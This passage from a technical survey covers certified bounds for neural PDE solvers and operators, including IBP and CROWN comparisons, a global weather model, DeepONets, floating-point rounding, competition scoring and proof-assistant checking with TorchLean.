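| Poisson, two-dimensional | Linearised IBP | 0.000465 | 7.5 | 10 s | 148 |
| Burgers | Linearised IBP | 0.0247 | 4.9 | 2 min | 126 |

Unlike ordinary sampled estimates, each sampled width is a guaranteed lower bound on the true width. Hsiang and colleagues tried 4,096 smooth perturbations, chose the two inputs whose outputs differed most, and used the verifier to enclose both outputs.

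CROWN reduced the ratio for one-dimensional Poisson from 56 to 4.9, but it took more than 3,000 times as long as IBP. For Helmholtz, CROWN could reduce the ratio only slightly, because the near-resonant operator already has a wide true range.

For the two-dimensional problems, plain IBP was almost useless, and two changes together made it work. The first tracks how the output responds to the perturbation h, instead of giving each neuron an independent interval:

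𝒢(a₀ + h) = 𝒢(a₀) + Th + ρ(h).

Here 𝒢 is the network, a₀ the unperturbed input, T a linear operator and ρ(h) a remainder. The verifier fixes one slope for each activation on each cell and combines these slopes with the Fourier layers to get T, so the effects of h along different paths can cancel. It uses intervals to bound the remainder, which stays small because it shrinks roughly with the square of the perturbation. The second change encloses the function on each cell between two surfaces fitted through the four corners, instead of two flat planes.

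| Method | Ratio, two-dimensional Poisson | Ratio, Burgers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP | 2,069 | 987 |
| With fitted surfaces | 651 | 846 |
| With linear response | 1,416 | 739 |
| With both | 7.5 | 4.9 |

Neither change helps much alone because the slack has two sources. For two-dimensional Poisson, the certified width is 0.040 with only the surfaces and 0.087 with only the linear response. These widths add up to almost exactly the plain IBP width of 0.1275, so each change seems to remove one source without affecting the other.

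The reported running times and memory use are only a rough guide. The paper reports 10 seconds and 148 GiB for the two-dimensional Poisson run in its main results, but 3 seconds and 18.5 GiB for the same run in its comparison of these variants.

Hsiang and colleagues also ran auto_LiRPA on the networks at their training resolutions. For one-dimensional Poisson, grid CROWN reached a ratio of 4.1 in 0.36 seconds, compared with 4.9 in 31 minutes for the function-space version. For the two-dimensional problems, grid CROWN's ratios were 451 and 799. These comparisons are imperfect because the two methods certify different operators, one with sums over grid points and the other with integrals. The sampled widths also differ, by about a third for two-dimensional Poisson. Much of the function-space version's advantage in two dimensions comes from tracking the linear response, which might also tighten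 grid bounds.

Users always run the discrete network, whose output approaches that of the continuous operator as N grows, under suitable smoothness assumptions. But a function-space certificate does not bound the difference between the two outputs at a finite N, such as 64. A guarantee for the deployed software would also need a bound on this discretisation error.

### Tight residuals for one fixed input

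The residual certificates described earlier also use IBP, but their intervals are much tighter than those in the robustness tests because the input is one fixed function. The only uncertainty about the function in each layer comes from quadrature error and variation within a cell. Hsiang and colleagues made both very small by using 33 million cells in one dimension and 268 million for two-dimensional Poisson. Because the uncertainty starts so small, IBP loosens the bounds only a little by not tracking dependence between neurons.

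In two dimensions, they also store each derivative on a cell as a central value, a slope in each direction and a remainder. When the verifier adds u_xx and u_yy, opposite slopes cancel and only the remainders add up, which shrink with h². Haugen and colleagues' expansions around the centre of a box work similarly.

Each new input needs its own certificate, which took between half a minute and nine minutes to compute. ∂-CROWN took 3.2 days for the Burgers PINN, but that run used a laptop and a lower viscosity, so the times are not directly comparable.

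A certificate can be tight even when the network is inaccurate. The one-dimensional Poisson model used for the residual tests had an average relative error of 58% on its test inputs. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky rollout, the model broke down after step 8, but the bounds on the residual's L² norm still stayed within 15% of each other. A user could therefore stop trusting the forecast at that point without knowing the true solution.

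### A global weather model

The largest network Hsiang and colleagues certified is a spherical Fourier neural operator with 572.5 million parameters in eight layers. It replaces ordinary waves with spherical harmonics, the corresponding patterns on a sphere. It predicts the values of 73 atmospheric variables six hours ahead on a global 0.25° grid, given their current values.

They bounded the highest temperature the model predicts two metres above the ground in California at 5 p.m. on 15 July 2023. The region is a latitude–longitude box that also contains Nevada and part of the Pacific. The verifier used Clenshaw–Curtis quadrature, whose sample points are equally spaced in angle from pole to pole and so match the usual latitude–longitude grids. It also had to bound the averages and variances that the model's normalisation steps compute over the whole globe.

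The maximum forecast temperature is certified to lie between 47.200°C and 47.240°C, an interval 0.0396°C wide. The calculation took 3.64 hours on one GPU. The highest sampled forecast, 47.194°C, is slightly below this interval. The peak may lie between grid points, or the difference may come from comparing the continuous operator with its discrete version.

The certificate bounds the forecast, not the actual temperature. Hsiang and colleagues turned the gridded weather data into a continuous function by summing spherical harmonics up to degree 239. This sum cannot represent features narrower than about 0.75°, or three grid spacings. The certificate covers this smoothed function, which may differ from the true atmosphere between the measured values.

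A forecaster would also want to know how much measurement errors could change the prediction, but the method cannot yet give a useful answer for this model. Slack grows exponentially with depth when the input is uncertain, so Hsiang and colleagues did not certify robustness for the eight-layer weather model or for repeated Kuramoto–Sivashinsky steps. They propose adding slope optimisation and branch and bound to the function-space method. A residual certificate is also impossible, because no known closed-form equation describes everything the weather model predicts.

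### DeepONets

A DeepONet avoids part of the grid problem through its design. It consists of two ordinary networks. The branch network receives the input function's values at m fixed sensor points and returns q numbers βᵢ. The trunk network receives a position x and returns q numbers τᵢ. The prediction is

𝒢(u)(x) = Σᵢ βᵢ(u) τᵢ(x).

A perturbation that is zero at every sensor can't change this output. Bounds for a box of sensor values therefore hold for every function whose sensor values lie in that box, whatever its values between the sensors. However, the true solution may respond to such a perturbation even though the network does not. The output location x is an ordinary network input, so a verifier could treat it as an interval, as it does for a PINN.

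In *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026) ran IBP and CROWN on DeepONets through auto_LiRPA. The sensor values were intervals, and the positions x were exact. They wanted the output interval to match the range of true solutions, so they trained the networks on pairs of input and output intervals. One version of the loss compared both ends of the computed interval with the true ones, and another compared only the midpoints. The table shows the results for a one-dimensional Poisson equation with 100 sensors and 500 training examples. Coverage is the average share of the true interval that lies inside the computed one.

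| Method | Loss | Computed/true width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Both ends | 2.07 | 69% |
| CROWN | Both ends | 1.08 | 90% |
| IBP | Midpoints | 12.5 | 100% |
| CROWN | Midpoints | 2.17 | 97% |

The bounds enclose what the network can output, but the network only approximates the equation, so sound bounds can still have coverage below 100%. The midpoint rows show how loose each method is when training does nothing to narrow the bounds. Training on both ends narrowed the IBP intervals by a factor of six, but many of them then missed part of the true range.

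Engineers rarely have interval data, so Faza and colleagues also built approximate training intervals by grouping similar examples. Those intervals were often wrong, and CROWN trained on both ends of them covered only 25% of the true range, compared with 86% for training on midpoints.

Statistical methods can calibrate bounds on an operator's error directly against known solutions. Hsiang and colleagues describe one that trains a second operator to predict uncertainty bands, then widens or narrows them using held-out examples. The bands account for the network's error relative to the true solution and require no stability constant. But the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability over inputs like those in the held-out set, so it cannot rule out a large error for a particular input.

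## Rounding errors and machine-checked certificates

CROWN's inequalities hold for real numbers, but a verifier evaluates them in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of digits. Rounding can therefore make a computed bound slightly wrong. The network also runs in floating point, so the program a user runs does not compute exactly the function that CROWN analyzes.

### How rounding breaks a bound

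Single precision, a common format on graphics processors, stores 24 significant binary digits, so neighbouring stored numbers between 1 and 2 are 2⁻²³ apart. After each addition or multiplication, the processor normally rounds the result to the nearest number it can store, which causes a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In double precision, u is about 10⁻¹⁶.

Rounding in a single operation can invalidate a bound. The exact value of 1 + 2⁻²⁴ lies halfway between two single-precision numbers, and the standard rule rounds it down to 1, so a verifier that reports 1 as an upper bound on the sum is wrong. *TorchLean* includes this sum in a set of stress tests, where ordinary single-precision intervals failed to contain the exact result. They also failed for the exponential function on [−1, 1], where the exact upper end is e, about 2.71828183, but the nearest single-precision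 number is slightly lower, about 2.71828175.

Errors accumulate in sums. A neuron with n inputs adds n products wᵢzᵢ, and the computed sum can differ from the exact one by roughly

n u Σᵢ |wᵢzᵢ|.

For 20 inputs between −1 and 1, with absolute weights that add up to 3.6, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Later layers multiply the error by their own weights, as they do with any other slack. Actual errors are usually much smaller because positive and negative errors partly cancel, but a guarantee must hold even when they don't.

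The usual fix is outward rounding. IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, also lets a program round each result down or up. If a verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, its intervals always contain the exact result. For the sum above, it would report [1, 1 + 2⁻²³]. Tanaka and Yatabe use the interval library INTLAB for this. The coefficients of linear bounds also contain rounding errors. Singh and colleagues handled these in DeepPoly (2019) by using intervals as coefficients.

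Standard matrix routines on a GPU round to the nearest representable number. A verifier can still use them if it widens each result by a rigorous version of the error formula above. Computing this error takes roughly one more matrix multiplication per layer, using the absolute values of the weights and inputs.

IEEE 754 precisely specifies addition, multiplication, division and square roots, but it largely leaves functions like tanh to software libraries, which can return slightly different values. A rigorous PINN verifier therefore needs proven bounds on its computed values of tanh, tanh′ and tanh″.

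### When the error is large enough to matter

For the Burgers network that Eiras and colleagues certified, the boundary errors are at most about 0.001, so a rounding error of 10⁻⁶ in the velocity would change these bounds by 0.1%. It would change the squared bounds by only 0.2%, even though they are about 10⁻⁶, just ten times the relative spacing of single precision.

The margin for rounding error is even larger for the residual. At the steep front, the convective and viscous terms each reach about 60. A relative error of 10⁻⁷ in each would change the residual by about 10⁻⁵, while the certified bound is 0.32. Even if the network's eight layers amplified the error a thousandfold, it would be only about 0.01.

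Rounding errors matter more when the certified residual is very small. Mukherjee and colleagues certified a residual of 0.000072 for a wave equation, using a network with 1,600 hidden neurons. The network's second derivative is a sum of 1,600 terms, each of which contains the square of an input weight. Suppose, for illustration, that the absolute values of those terms added up to 100. The worst-case rounding error would then be about 0.01 in single precision, more than a hundred times the certified residual, but only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ in double precision. A verifier should therefore use double precision when large terms nearly cancel.

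Splitting the input into smaller boxes reduces the slack from the linear bounds, but it does not remove rounding error, because every box still requires the same sums. The rounding error is probably smaller than the slack in a loose certificate, but may exceed it in a very tight one.

A residual also has a clear meaning only in exact arithmetic. A single-precision network can return only finitely many values, so it is a step function with no useful derivatives. The certificate describes the smooth function defined by the stored weights. To cover the deployed program's output, the bound on the solution error must be increased by the program's rounding error. That rounding error would usually be negligible compared with a solution error bound like 0.004.

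### Networks built to fool verifiers

Robustness proofs are more vulnerable to rounding errors because they depend on the sign of a margin that may be almost zero. Jia and Rinard exploited this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They searched for counterexamples to a complete verifier's robustness proofs for a trained classifier. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

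A small example shows how such a network can work. In exact arithmetic, the function

ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

equals x for every x between 0 and 1. A verifier can therefore prove that it is at least 0.5 on [0.5, 1]. In single precision, numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so adding x has no effect and the program returns 0.

This failure occurs because the deployed program does not compute the exact function that the verifier bounds. Outward rounding in the verifier would not prevent it, because the bound on the exact function is already correct. *TorchLean* cites a 2025 paper by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, *No Soundness in the Real World*, which distinguishes soundness for the exact function from soundness for the deployed program. Its networks detect details of the machine they run on, such as the order of operations, and change their behaviour accordingly. The order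 matters because single-precision arithmetic gives 0 for (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 but 1 for (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1. All the verifiers tested in the paper were vulnerable.

A verifier can cover the deployed program by including the rounding of every network operation in its bounds. If the order of operations may vary, the bounds must cover every possible order. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network like these, so the risk is probably small for most scientific models. The risk matters more when the network comes from someone with a reason to seek a false certificate.

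### How VNN-COMP detects wrong answers

The organisers of the verification competition usually don't know the correct answer to a problem in advance. If two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, which must supply an input that really violates the property. If it does, any tool that claimed to have proved the property receives the 150-point penalty.

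Checking a counterexample also uses floating-point arithmetic. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance in the constraints, so one tool could prove the original property while another found a violation of the relaxed version, and both could count as correct.

In 2026 the organisers required the submitted input to satisfy its constraints exactly. They checked the output by running the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. If the output missed a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still earned full points, but the organisers did not use its answer to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. For example, if the property requires an output to stay below zero and the reference run gives −0.00005, both a tool that submits this input and a tool that proved the property score.

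The reference run also rounds, so the result for a borderline input can depend on the software version. The procedure also misses some false proofs, because a wrong claim that a property holds is penalized only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner, ran in single or double precision. Another entrant, ACT, tests its bounds by running the network at sample points and checking that the results lie within them. This can expose a faulty bound but cannot prove that a bound is correct.

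Tools can also disagree because they parse properties differently. Each team used to write its own parser for the competition's property files, and these parsers accepted slightly different syntax. A new version of the file format has a formal grammar and shared parsers, which should reduce the risk of a tool proving the wrong property.

### Networks defined inside a proof assistant

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a mathematical argument with a small trusted program called the kernel. TorchLean, released in February 2026, defines a network once in Lean, as a graph of operations, then runs and verifies that same graph. In the usual workflow, the verifier receives an exported copy, and the export may change what the network computes.

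*TorchLean* separates what Lean proves from what it only checks or assumes:

| Component | Status |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation computes the correct first derivative in real arithmetic | Proved, given correct rules for each operation |
| Interval bounds enclose every value in the graph | Proved for a limited set of operations |
| Lean's single-precision model gives the exact result, then rounds it | Proved for basic arithmetic without overflow |
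| Translation of a network into the graph | Proved for simple forward computations |
| CROWN bounds from an outside verifier | Checked by recomputing them |
| Bounds on special functions from the Arb library | Trusted |
| Processors and GPU code behave like Lean's model | Assumed |

Lean checks an imported CROWN certificate one graph node at a time. It recomputes each pair of linear bounds from the earlier ones and rejects the certificate if its bounds don't match the recomputed ones. The outside verifier can use any search method, because Lean checks only the result. If a certificate marks a ReLU neuron as always on but the neuron's input range is [−1, 2], Lean rejects the certificate.

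According to TorchLean's manual (LeanDojo's *Verification*), the checker compares imported bounds with its own only up to a tolerance, to allow for rounding in the file. A strict guarantee should therefore use Lean's number or add the tolerance to the imported one. The manual lists tanh among the operations the interval proof covers, but marks some bounds on exponential-type functions as unproven heuristics. A user therefore has to check which rules a certificate relies on.

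To bound a PINN's residual, TorchLean first bounds u with intervals or linear bounds. Separate passes through the original graph then produce intervals for the first and second derivatives. The proof about backpropagation covers only first derivatives, and the system does not obtain second derivatives by differentiating the backward pass. For Burgers' equation, the published example checker combines the intervals as

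[u_t] + [u][u_x] − ν[u_xx],

where ν is the viscosity, and accepts if the result lies between −ε and ε. The accompanying theorem takes it as given that the derivative intervals are sound.

Combining separate intervals loses the cancellation between terms. TorchLean can compensate by splitting the input box, which LeanDojo's *PINN CLI* describes for one and two inputs. LeanDojo's *Scientific ML Verification* also lists McCormick-style bounds and branch and bound.

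The examples are small. LeanDojo's *PINN Core* describes tanh networks with one or two inputs, and the paper gives no certified residual to compare with those from ∂-CROWN. On 30 problems with a handwritten-digit classifier, TorchLean's CROWN proved 6 properties in 13 seconds, while α-CROWN in Python proved 13 in 81 seconds. For speed, the Lean runs used the processor's double-precision arithmetic, which Lean's kernel cannot check, so those 6 results also depend on that arithmetic being correct.

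One stage of refining a neural controller took 1,212 seconds in Lean's exact model of single precision, about 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds it took in ordinary Python. But checking a finished certificate can be fast. Lean checked each robustness certificate for a linear digit classifier in about 0.03 milliseconds.

### Three levels of assurance

The available methods differ in what a user still has to trust.

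| Level | Remaining assumptions | Demonstrated scale | Scientific examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary floating point | Rounding is harmless; the code and the exported network are correct | Millions of boxes for one PINN | ∂-CROWN and the residuals certified with auto_LiRPA or α,β-CROWN |
| Intervals with outward rounding | The code and the interval library are correct | Single differential equations in time, verified in seconds | Tanaka and Yatabe |
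| Proof assistant | The kernel is correct; the hardware and any trusted components match their models | Small networks with one or two inputs | *TorchLean*, for parts of the argument |

Most of the certificates for partial differential equations are at the first level. Their inequalities are theorems, but the published numbers are valid only if rounding errors are small. The errors are very likely small enough for the Burgers PINN, since they should be far below the certified residual.

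The neural operator certificates from Hsiang and colleagues fall between the first two levels. Their integration errors are rigorously bounded, but the 10⁻¹⁰⁶ figure from the Poisson test leaves out rounding error, which is around 10⁻¹⁶ even in double precision. Arb would have bounded the rounding error too, but it would have taken days instead of seconds. Their weather forecast interval is 0.04°C wide. Single-precision numbers near 320, the forecast temperature in kelvin, are about 0.00003 apart, so the interval spans roughly 1,300 of them. That leaves some room for rounding error, but an eight-layer model performs so many operations that a separate proof is needed to show the error stays within that margin.

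Interval arithmetic can be faster than this if it uses outward rounding in double precision, which needs only about 16 digits, whereas Arb can work with hundreds. The main practical drawback of outward rounding is that a verifier must add error terms to use fast GPU routines.

A practical compromise is to search in ordinary floating point and recompute only the final bounds rigorously. For the Burgers PINN, that means rechecking about six million boxes. A second program would have to confirm that the boxes cover the domain and bound the residual on each one, but not repeat the search. If rigorous intervals took ten times as long per box as ∂-CROWN's 0.035 seconds, this would take about 24 days on the same laptop, and the boxes could be divided among many machines. With the 80,000-fold slowdown of Lean's single-precision model, it would take more than 500 years on the laptop.
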